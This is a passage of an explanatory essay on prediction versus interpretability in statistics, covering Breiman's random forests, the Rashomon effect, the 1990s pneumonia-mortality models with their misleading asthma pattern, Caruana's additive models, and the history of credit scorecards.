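pay = 60 + years − 10 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man).

This equation matches every salary exactly. Its last coefficient implies that women earn 10,000 less than men with the same experience, but the department ignores gender when it sets pay. Pay levels off after twenty years, which a straight line can't fit, so the gender term makes up the difference.

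Tests of fit would not reveal the error here, and Breiman thought they seldom reveal such errors. He once simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled departure from linearity, and the standard tests did not reject a linear equation until the departure was extreme. He preferred to test predictions on new cases, because an equation that predicts badly must describe nature poorly. But an equation can predict well and still be wrong. The department's equation will predict new salaries perfectly as long as men have twenty years of service and women have ten or thirty. It will fail for a man with ten years of service, predicting a salary of 70,000 instead of 60,000.

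### How a random forest works

Breiman's preferred algorithm, the random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees. Efron (2020) describes the procedure for yes-or-no outcomes in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*.

1. From a data set of n cases, draw n at random, returning each one before drawing the next. Some cases come up several times and others not at all.
2. Build a decision tree from this sample. At each split, consider only a few randomly chosen variables, typically about the square root of the total number.
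3. Repeat this to get between 100 and 1,000 trees.
4. To classify a new case, run it through every tree and take the majority vote.

Voting helps when trees make different mistakes, because the majority can be right even if one tree is wrong. If three trees are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 per cent. Trees built from the same data share many mistakes, so the actual gain per tree is smaller. The random samples and random choices of variables make the trees less alike.

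Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on all of them. But he considered them harder to interpret, giving single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

A forest can still provide a ranking of the variables. Each tree's random sample leaves out some of the cases. With 155 cases, the chance that a given one is never drawn is (154/155)¹⁵⁵, or about 0.37, so each tree leaves out about 57. To measure a variable's importance, the program shuffles its values among the left-out cases, which destroys any connection between the variable and the outcome, and runs those cases through the tree again. If the trees' error rate rises from 12 to 18 per cent, the variable's importance is 50 per cent, the relative increase in error.

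### The hepatitis patients

Breiman applied both approaches to the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. The records contained 19 variables, which he identified only by number. He estimated an error rate by fitting a model to a random 90 per cent of the patients and testing it on the rest, repeating this 100 times and averaging the results.

| Model | Variables used | Error rate | Approximate errors in 155 patients |
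|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | None | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% | 30 |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% | 19 |
| Random forest | 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% | 22 |

With all 19 variables, the forest made almost 30 per cent fewer errors than logistic regression. The two methods also ranked different variables as most important. Statisticians usually rank the variables in a logistic regression by dividing each coefficient by its standard error, a measure of how much the coefficient would vary from sample to sample. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest this way, but a logistic regression that used only those two did worse than predicting that everyone survives. In the forest, variables 12 and 17 ranked highest. Either one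 alone predicted survival nearly as well as all 19 together, and using both was no better than using one, because they were highly correlated. Breiman concluded that the more accurate model also gave more reliable information about the disease.

His figures also support a different reading. Logistic regression did better with variable 12 alone than with all 19 variables. Much of its trouble therefore came from estimating 19 weights from only 32 deaths, and not from the form of the equation. The one-variable equation made about five more errors than the full forest, and any doctor could read it. (Breiman tried variable 12 because the forest had picked it out on the same patients, so its error rate may be slightly flattering.)

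Breiman's ranking of the variables was also open to doubt. An earlier analyst had selected variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. In 1983 Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the records, and none of the four was selected in more than 60 per cent of them. Breiman thought that 12 and 17 had been selected in place of each other. Efron replied, in a comment printed with the paper, that one or the other had appeared in 60 per cent of the resamples, hardly more than the 59 per cent for variable 19 alone. He asked in what sense any of these variables was "important". Breiman admitted that the word had no satisfactory theoretical definition yet.

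Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, raised another difficulty in his comment. Even if a variable was important in an accurate model, he expected that someone could replace it with other inputs and build an equally accurate model.

### The Rashomon effect

Hoadley's objection is closely related to the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for when many different models predict about equally well on the same data. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a violent incident report the same facts but tell very different stories.

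Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five. Usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest, and Breiman wrote out three that might do so:

y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇

y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂

y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

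Only x₈ appears in more than one of the three equations, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. A statistician could publish any of them and defend its accuracy, but each would give readers a different idea of which variables matter.

The effect also occurs beyond linear equations. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights, and the runs produced 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the effect to lost information. Data capture only part of the world, and more than one model can fill the gaps.

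### Two lessons from one effect

Breiman concluded that statisticians should distrust any single equation as a description of nature. He recommended combining many models, which improves accuracy and makes the result depend less on accidents of the data. The combination is usually unreadable, but he accepted this because he thought accuracy and simplicity generally conflict. He described a computer scientist who managed money with large neural networks. To satisfy his clients, the man fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. Breiman took this as evidence that interpretability was a secondary goal.

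Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect removes the conflict between accuracy and simplicity. In Rudin's view, if many models predict equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read, and people should use that one.

Her argument treats each possible model as a point in a space where similar functions lie close together. If there are very many good models, they fill whole regions of this space. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so a large enough region of good models around a complicated one will also contain a simple one. Noise in the outcomes helps make these regions large. Complicated models tend to fit accidents in noisy training data and then predict new cases badly, so analysts move towards simpler families of models, in which a larger share of the members perform about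 equally well.

Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Additive models qualify. They fit a separate curve for each feature, so risk can, for example, fall with age and then level off. The best small decision tree also qualifies. Breiman had judged trees by the results of his own 1984 method, which can miss the best small tree. Newer programs can find accurate small trees within minutes.

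In the title of a 2019 paper, Rudin urged readers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A post hoc explanation can't agree with the original model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation as the model. Where the two disagree, the explanation is wrong about a decision that someone may have to justify. The money manager's clients faced this problem, since they were shown the trees while the manager used the networks to choose stocks.

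### Where a readable model is likely to exist

Rudin limits her claim to noisy data in tables, and there she has good evidence. In 2001 Hoadley reported that an additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same credit data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. When her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, and the power engineers could read the regression and help the team correct its data.

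Results from statisticians with no stake in her argument mostly agree with it. Efron found error rates of 17 per cent for a random forest and 18 per cent for a single small tree on the records of 812 very sick newborns, about a quarter of whom died. In Breiman's comparisons, the forest reduced the error only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent on diabetes records, where outcomes are uncertain, but from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent on recognising letters, where they aren't. A one-variable equation came fairly close to the forest even on the hepatitis data, which Breiman chose to show a forest's advantages.

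Still, the argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a good simple model exists. It assumes that the set of good models is large and that simple functions approximate the complicated ones well, and an analyst often has to try simple models to find out whether this is true. Much of the experimental work Rudin cites comes from her own group, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

The evidence is much thinner for images and text. Rudin accepts that large neural networks dominate both, and attributes this to the absence of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. That can't be the whole explanation, because the next word in a sentence is often uncertain, yet large networks predict it far better than any model that fits on an index card. The features probably matter too, since a person would learn very little from even a short equation in the brightness of three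 pixels.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) studied the Rashomon effect in models of driving scenes, but gave the models a graph of each scene instead of raw pixels. People had therefore already done some of the work of making the features meaningful. The paper repeats Breiman's warning that the effect limits how far anyone can rely on a ranking of features.

The same warning applies to readable models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) shows three examples from a set of 92 additive models and points out that such models can have similar accuracy but very different structures. It describes the question of which one to show people as largely unexplored. Having a choice can be useful. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that people can pick a model that also meets requirements such as fairness without losing accuracy. But having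 a choice also means that someone who reads the chosen model learns how that model makes predictions, not necessarily how nature works.

Rudin agrees. She writes that past crimes may help predict future ones without causing them. To estimate how much a variable matters in the world, her group calculates its importance across many good models and many resamples of the data. The two lessons are therefore compatible. A bank or hospital can use one readable equation to make decisions without treating its coefficients as facts about people or diseases.

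### Predictions outside the data

David Cox defended the older culture in a comment on Breiman's paper. He had a personal interest, since Breiman had complained that medical journals used Cox's survival model by default. Cox accepted that a black box may be best for short-term economic forecasts or for predicting floods in real time, because conditions resemble those in the data. But people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. He asked how many fewer Americans would develop cancer if doctors used 10 per cent fewer X-rays. Past records provide only indirect evidence on this, and an answer requires some understanding of how X-rays cause cancer.

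Breiman agreed about such cases. He and Cox differed more over how statisticians usually work. Cox called Breiman's account a caricature and said that a good statistician chooses a model to suit a scientific question and treats significance tests as rough guides. Breiman answered that people who ran standard software packages outnumbered such careful modellers by at least 100 to 1. Both may have been right, since Cox was describing good practice rather than common practice.

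The blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2020) argues that neither culture can answer questions like the one about X-rays, because both only describe patterns in data. For example, an equation with a gender penalty and one in which pay levels off both fit the invented department's salaries perfectly, but they predict different pay for a man with ten years of service. More data of the same kind would never show which equation is right.

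Efron's comment was less hostile than Cox's, though he thought the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He wrote that a post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor who studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease. He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning them.

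Efron later changed his mind about where the field was heading. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* quotes his concession that "Breiman turned out to be more prescient than me". He also reported a striking success for random forests on data from 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer, with 6,033 genes measured in each man. He trained forests on half of the men and tested them on the other half, and most often they misclassified only two of the 51. He still did not judge models by prediction alone. He wrote that these algorithms needed substantial development before scientists could use them routinely, and *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* (2020) quotes his view that giving up mathematical models comes close to giving up on understanding nature.

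### Models that fit neither culture

Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, thinks Breiman was right about prediction but wrong about Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes a parameter's plausible values before anyone looks at the data. Breiman counted Bayesians among the data modellers. Gelman replies that Bayesians don't have to believe their equations are true, because a prior can be used just to keep predictions from following the data too closely.

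Suppose a small hospital loses two of its first four patients with a disease, and the death rate at similar hospitals is about 25 per cent. A prior equivalent to 20 patients at that rate adds 20 patients and five deaths to the hospital's record, so the estimate becomes 7/24, or about 29 per cent, instead of 50. For a hospital that had lost 200 of 400 patients, the same prior would give about 49 per cent. The statistician can test whether the adjusted estimates predict better on later patients, as Breiman would test a random forest. In a hierarchical model, the data from all the hospitals also help determine how strong the adjustment should be. Gelman regards such models and random forests as closely related because both fit a lot of detail while guarding against overfitting.

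*Breiman's two cultures* (2021) points out that the division also leaves out mechanistic models, whose equations come from scientific theory, as Gauss's ellipse did. The standard regression equations Breiman criticised were mostly general-purpose forms, chosen partly for their simplicity. A model can also combine theory with learning, as the graph network of Lemos and colleagues did.

Even an equation from theory can mislead if the numbers put into it are wrong. *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots* (2021) describes a British study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic that used a standard type of epidemic model. The researchers assumed that only 0.1 per cent of the population was at risk of severe disease. If severe cases are that rare, a given number of deaths implies a huge number of infections, and the study suggested that half of the United Kingdom might already have been infected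 by 19 March 2020. Data from China and Italy had already indicated that the disease killed a much larger share of the people it infected.

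## Pneumonia risk: a more accurate network that was not used

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia has to decide whether the patient should go to hospital. The disease can be fatal, but most patients recover, and a hospital stay is expensive and exposes them to other infections. In the mid-1990s a large American research project tested whether models could help by predicting which patients were likely to die. Its researchers trained a neural network that predicted better than logistic regression, but decided it was too risky to use on real patients.

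### Eight models of the same patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 per cent of the patients died. The researchers built each model from 9,847 records and tested it on the other 4,352. The methods included logistic regression, a neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, and a nearest-neighbour rule that estimated a new patient's risk as the death rate among the 400 most similar past patients.

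People made many choices before any of these programs ran. The hospital database contained more than 250 variables, and clinicians picked 46 that they knew or suspected were connected with death from pneumonia. Seventeen of these were continuous measurements, which the clinicians also divided into medically meaningful ranges. For example, they split breathing rate at 30 breaths a minute and heart rate at 125 and 151 beats a minute. The neural network received both versions of these measurements, which gave it 63 inputs. It had eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

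The researchers wanted to find patients who could safely stay at home, so they counted the deaths among the patients each model ranked as safest, from the safest 10 per cent of the test group to the safest 60 per cent. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. When the models classed about 30 per cent of the patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those patients had died.

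The lowest error rate always came from the neural network, logistic regression or a type of decision tree, but few of the differences came close to statistical significance. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a future study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show that another model really differed from logistic regression. (Logistic regression may also have had a small unfair advantage, because the people who built it had used the test patients when they chose its variables.)

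The models differed far more in size. One needed only nine variables and ten parameters, while the nearest-neighbour rule needed all the training records, which contained more than 620,000 numbers. The researchers thought doctors could use the smallest models on paper, without a computer.

### The Pneumonia Severity Index

Michael Fine, a doctor who worked on the comparison, also led the development of a pen-and-paper rule now called the Pneumonia Severity Index. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, derived it from 14,199 inpatients, evidently the same ones used in the comparison. A doctor adds up points for the patient's age, other diseases and abnormal findings, and the total places the patient in one of five risk classes.

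MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* gives 20 points for a low sodium level and 10 for fluid around the lungs. It recommends treatment at home for totals up to 90 and admission above that. For a patient with 65 points from age and other findings, low sodium and fluid around the lungs would raise the total to 95 and change the recommendation from home treatment to admission.

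Fine and colleagues checked the rule on 38,039 inpatients from 1991 and on another 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. Of the 2,287, 1,575 fell into the three lowest risk classes. Seven of these low-risk patients died, four from causes related to pneumonia.

American guidelines still recommend that doctors deciding whether to admit a patient use the index alongside their own judgement, in preference to a shorter score called CURB-65. This 2019 recommendation appears in Guideline Central's *Diagnosis and Treatment of Adults with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*. The American Thoracic Society's latest update, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), covers four other questions and doesn't revisit it.

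British practice differs. NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), a quality standard from the body that issues guidance to the health service in England, specifies the CURB-65 score in hospitals. The score is named after its five items, which are confusion, urea, respiratory rate, blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Family doctors use a version without urea, which requires a blood test. A review, *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia*, reports that most major international guidelines combine a severity score with clinical judgement. Nearly thirty years after the comparison of eight models, guidelines still recommend scores for this decision that can be added up by hand.

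### The asthma finding

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what the researchers on the 1990s project found when they read their models. The rule learner had produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The logistic regression had given asthma a negative weight, which also lowered the predicted risk. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so this looked like a mistake.

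Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, gave a fuller account in a conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017). He recalls that the researchers raised the rule at their next meeting with the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern. The doctors suggested that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some directly to intensive care. They thought this treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than others. The 2015 paper states this explanation as fact, while the talk presents it as what the doctors thought most likely. Neither account includes treatment records that would confirm it.

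An invented example shows why the pattern is dangerous. Suppose that with ordinary hospital care, pneumonia kills 12 per cent of patients without asthma and 20 per cent of those with it. Hospitals give the asthmatic patients intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 6 per cent. A model trained on the records will correctly learn that 6 per cent of asthmatic patients die, compared with 12 per cent of the others. If a hospital then uses the model to decide who can go home, it will send the asthmatic patients home first, without the intensive care that lowered their death rate.

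More data of the same kind would not help, because every patient in the records had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues recognised this limitation. They don't report the asthma finding in their paper, but they state that any use of their models would depend on the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma violates this assumption. Only data from sending patients home or to hospital at random would fully avoid the problem, and Cooper and colleagues ruled that out as unethical. David Cox raised the same difficulty when he asked Breiman about X-rays.

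Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting costs should still take the pattern into account, because asthmatic patients will presumably go on receiving the same care. Whether the model is right therefore depends on what people use it for, and a test of accuracy on past patients can't settle that.

### Why the researchers rejected the network

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern because simpler models had found it in the data, but nobody had seen it inside the network. They knew they could remove it by retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, leaving out the asthma variable, or changing the records so that every asthmatic patient counted as a death.

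The researchers worried that the network might have learned other patterns of this kind. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers could read every rule the rule learner produced and every weight in the logistic regression, and could delete or change any that looked dangerous. They could not do the same with the network, so they used logistic regression.

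They could still have experimented on the network, for example by changing the asthma entry in each patient's record, noting how the predicted risk changed, and repeating this for the other 45 variables. This would probably have exposed the asthma problem and perhaps others. But it would not have revealed every problem, because the effect of one variable can depend on the others, and 46 variables form 1,035 pairs, plus larger combinations.

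Reading a simple model doesn't guarantee finding every such pattern either. Caruana reports that a later model found the same kind of pattern for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner happened not to produce rules for them.

On the 14,199 patients described here, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead in AUC over logistic regression at only about 0.02, which fits the small differences that Cooper and colleagues found. The researchers therefore gave up little accuracy on these patients by choosing the readable model. People who retell this story often give the AUCs as 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, but those figures come from a different pneumonia dataset, where the same choice would have reduced accuracy much more.

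### Additive models

Twenty years later, Caruana and his colleagues returned to the same patients with a kind of model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. Statisticians had invented the generalized additive model in the 1980s. It extends logistic regression by replacing each weight with a curve. For the 46 pneumonia variables, its equation is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆).

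Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. Each f is a curve that turns one variable into a risk score. If every curve is a straight line, the equation is an ordinary logistic regression. The scores for each variable average zero across the training patients, so a positive score raises the risk and a negative score lowers it.

To get a prediction, a person reads one score from each curve and adds the scores to a constant. The constant is about −2.2, which corresponds to the average risk of about 10 per cent. An age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other scores are all zero, the total is at least about −0.85, and 1/(1 + e^0.85) gives a risk of about 30 per cent or more.

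People choose the additive form, and training determines the shape of each curve. Caruana and colleagues used boosting, which builds the curves from many small decision trees.

1. Start with flat curves, so that every patient has the average risk.
2. Build a small tree that uses only one variable to predict the errors the model still makes.
3. Add a fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve.
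4. Do the same for the other variables, and keep going round until predictions on held-out patients stop improving.

Each tree splits its variable at a few thresholds, so the finished curve is a series of steps that can take almost any shape. The researchers repeated the process on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the differences between resamples to calculate error bars for each curve. They also tried an older method that fits smooth curves called splines, but it missed details and was only about as accurate as logistic regression.

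A purely additive model can't represent a variable whose effect depends on another variable. The pairwise version therefore adds terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which people can view as a coloured map with one variable along each side. The program fits the single curves first, ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and adds the best ones. It kept ten pairs, based on tests on held-out data, for a total of 56 terms. One pair combined age with cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest.

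The researchers tested the models on the same 4,352 patients as in 1997. They also tried a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
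| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 | 0.783 |

These results support Rudin's argument that a readable model can often match an unreadable one on noisy tabular data. The additive models did slightly better than the random forest on both problems, but Caruana and colleagues give no margins of error. Because the gaps are small and fewer than 500 of the pneumonia test patients died, the exact order of the models on that problem could easily be due to chance. The table includes no neural network, but Caruana says that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s, which is consistent with a network about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression.

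The logistic regression used ranges that clinicians had set in the 1990s, with age, for instance, divided into ten bands. When Caruana and colleagues gave the pairwise model those ranges instead of the original measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression. The clinicians had still chosen the 46 variables, but training seems to have improved on their work, mainly in how risk changes along each measurement.

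### What the curves revealed

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and anyone could see this in its graphs. In two other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to reduce the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more intensive care, and they recommended further investigation before anyone removed or edited these terms.

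An editor can easily set the asthma scores to zero, so that the model ignores asthma, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Because every term's scores average zero, removing a term barely changes the average prediction. But an editor who wants asthma to raise the risk has to decide by how much, and can't estimate this from the records because they contain no asthmatic patients who stayed at home. The amount has to come from a doctor's judgement or other research.

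The curves also revealed how the hospitals had recorded their data. The graph for heart rate showed a high risk for very slow and very fast hearts, and almost no change between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the researchers looked into this, they found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The database used zero for any value that was normal or missing, and 91 per cent of patients had a zero for heart rate. (The 1997 paper, of which Caruana was also an author, had described this coding in a note to a table.)

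Normal heart rates were coded as zero, so the flat part of the curve between 40 and 120 isn't based on any patients. A reader who didn't know this could easily take it as evidence that heart rate makes no difference in that range. The coding could also cause problems in use, because a hospital that entered a normal heart rate as 80 instead of zero would get a score from this part of the curve.

The graph for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, had a similar problem. Most patients had a value of zero, and the model lowered their predicted risk. The researchers suggested that doctors hadn't ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. If so, the score partly reflects a doctor's impression of the patient and would mislead if the hospital began testing everyone.

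### Problems with reading and editing

A curve in an additive model, like the weight in Lipton's flu example, depends on which other variables the model includes. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the variables, which lets training divide their combined effect among them in more than one way.

Suppose almost everyone with asthma also has a record of chronic lung disease, and that fitting the data requires a score 0.6 below average for patients with both. Training could give −0.6 to asthma and nothing to lung disease, or −0.3 to each, with nearly the same predictions. A doctor who set the asthma score to zero would remove the whole effect in the first case but only half of it in the second. The real model had negative scores for both conditions, so correcting only the asthma score would still leave the predicted risk too low for patients with both.

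Deleting the asthma variable before training isn't enough, because the model could then pick up part of the same pattern from related variables, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to recognise. Caruana therefore recommends keeping a troublesome variable during training and editing its term afterwards. The edit removes the unwanted effect completely only if training has captured all of it in that term.

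The model for predicting returns to hospital divides credit for hospital stays among overlapping terms. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93 per cent, the four largest contributions to the score came from the number of hospital stays ever, in the past twelve months, in the past six and in the past three. A stay last month counts in all four. Each term added between 0.21 and 0.31 to the score, and together they added about 1.1, which roughly triples the odds. Someone who read only one of the graphs would greatly underestimate how much recent hospital stays affect the prediction.

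That model had nearly 4,000 variables and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check as carefully as the 56 in the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much they contributed to one patient's risk and discussed the top six for each of three patients. This explains a single prediction well, but it is a poor way to find a dangerous term that affects patients nobody has looked at. Fear of such terms had been the main reason for rejecting the neural network.

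Readable curves also make it tempting to treat correlations as causes. The pneumonia curve for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers suggested that the first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might mean doctors treated patients over 85 differently. They said either jump could also come from overfitting or from other variables, including unrecorded ones. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. Even a readable model of that hospital's records can't show what would happen to these patients without aspirin.

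Caruana also claimed in the interview that every machine-learned model of medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. He was speaking from experience and gave no figures, and he helped develop the method he recommends as the remedy. But asthma, chest pain, heart disease and chronic lung disease are likely examples from the pneumonia data alone, so the claim is not far-fetched.

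The 2015 paper shows that the people who built an additive model could find suspicious terms in it. It doesn't test whether other doctors would find them, or whether their edits would make the model safer. Caruana told the journal that many users want only a red, yellow or green signal and would examine the model only if it strongly disagreed with them. If so, most of the checking would fall to the experts who review the model before a hospital starts using it.

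The usual test of accuracy also cannot show whether an edit was a good one. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so those with asthma died less often in both groups. A model corrected to give them a higher risk will predict their deaths less accurately, and its AUC will probably fall even if the correction would save lives. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed a better test, in which doctors would be randomly assigned to receive a model's predictions or not when deciding whom to admit. The model would prove useful if doctors who had the predictions sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as the other doctors' patients.

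## Credit scores: models that must give reasons

The pneumonia researchers wanted a readable model so they could check it before anyone used it. American lenders have a legal reason to want one. When they refuse someone credit, the law entitles the applicant to the specific reasons, so the lender has to know what lowered the score. Lenders have long met this duty with scorecards, which add up points for each fact about an applicant. Machine-learned models can predict repayment somewhat better, but the reasons for their scores are harder to work out.

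### Durand's loan records

Before the Second World War, a loan officer usually judged whether an applicant would repay. Durand (1941) noted in *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* that some writers grouped the evidence under three C's (character, capacity and capital). Another chapter of his book, *Scope and Purpose of the Study* (1941), describes lenders as relying on experience and intuition, sometimes aided by a mechanical routine.

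David Durand worked at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American institute. He asked 126 bankers which factors, apart from income, they considered important. He also collected records of about 7,200 past loans from 37 lenders and compared the good loans with the bad ones, one factor at a time. The table compares some of the bankers' opinions with the results he gave in *Summary of Findings* (1941).

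| Factor | Importance to bankers (all job-related factors = 100) | Relation to repayment in the loan records |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of employment | 71 | Clear |
| Past payment record | 63 | No data |
| Number of dependents | 18 | None found |
| Stability of residence | 3 | Fairly important |

The bankers had also given almost no weight to the borrower's sex, but women were considerably better risks than men, which surprised several credit executives. Income was unrelated to risk in most of the cash-loan samples. Durand suggested that this was partly because lenders had already turned away people with very low incomes.

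Durand then combined the factors into formulas using discriminant analysis, a method Fisher had published in 1936. It finds the weights that separate the average scores of two groups as widely as possible, relative to the spread within each group. The combined score distinguished good loans from bad better than any single factor, but he didn't expect lenders to use it. He had no data on character or past payments, and he thought only trained mathematicians could understand the theory behind the formulas.

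Durand also recognised that his records covered only people whom lenders had approved. A formula based on these records could help a lender reject more applicants, but gave little idea of which rejected applicants would have repaid. He suggested making experimental loans to people the lender would normally refuse. The pneumonia records had a similar gap, but it is harder for a hospital to fill because an experiment would risk patients' lives rather than money.

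### Simple formulas against expert judgement

Durand compared lenders' general opinions with loan records, but he never asked lenders to predict how individual loans would turn out. In other fields, psychologists compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas for outcomes like whether a prisoner would break parole. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 of these studies. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all of them, or in all but one, depending on how borderline cases are counted. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that no more than 5 per cent of the 136 studies in a later review favoured the experts.

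The experts' knowledge could still be useful. In one psychiatric comparison, the winning formula used the kind of impressions that staff routinely formed of their patients, and its advantage came from how it combined them.

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showed that even the weights often mattered little. He called a linear formula proper if its weights were the best possible for predicting the outcome, and improper if someone had chosen them another way, such as by making them all equal. In one example, 80 judges used ten measures to predict the grades of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois. The judges' predictions correlated on average at 0.33 with the real grades, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.60 with equal weights and 0.57 with weights fitted by regression and tested on students outside the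 sample used for fitting.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose two features, a and b, are in comparable units and have a correlation of 0.5, and the best formula is 2a + b. The total a + b then has a correlation of 4.5/√(7 × 3), or about 0.98, with the best formula, so the wrong weights make very little difference. Fitted weights also contain errors, especially in small samples, as they did in Breiman's regression on 19 hepatitis variables.

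Myers had also found, using applications to a finance company, that equal weights for all the items that predicted repayment worked as well as discriminant analysis or regression with automatic variable selection. But a modified discriminant analysis separated good accounts from bad ones better among the lowest scores, where a lender can avoid the most losses while turning away few good customers. Equal weights are a strong starting point, but a lender with many thousands of loans has good reason to improve on them.

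### How a scorecard works

In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded the company that would employ Bruce Hoadley, and they soon began selling scorecards to lenders. Their staff coded past application forms, and analysts used the results to calculate points for each answer. A card might give 12 points for six months or less at the present address, 16 for up to a year and 23 for up to two. The scorecard largely dealt with Durand's worry about complexity, because a clerk who knew no statistics could add up the points.

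To build a modern scorecard, people choose the features and usually cut each one into ranges. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each range. The weights add up to the natural logarithm of the odds of repayment, written ln(odds), and the lender converts this to a convenient scale:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds).

Suppose the lender wants 20 points to double the odds of repayment and a score of 600 to mean odds of 30 to 1. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, about 0.693, to the logarithm of the odds, so the factor is 20/0.693, or about 28.9. Since ln 30 is about 3.401, the offset is 600 minus 98.1, or about 501.9. One borrower in 31 fails to repay at 600 points, and one in 61 at 620, where the odds are 60 to 1.

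A range's points are its weight multiplied by the factor, so a weight of 0.5 is worth about 14 points. The lender can divide the offset among the features so that every answer receives positive points. Here is an invented card with a pass mark of 600.
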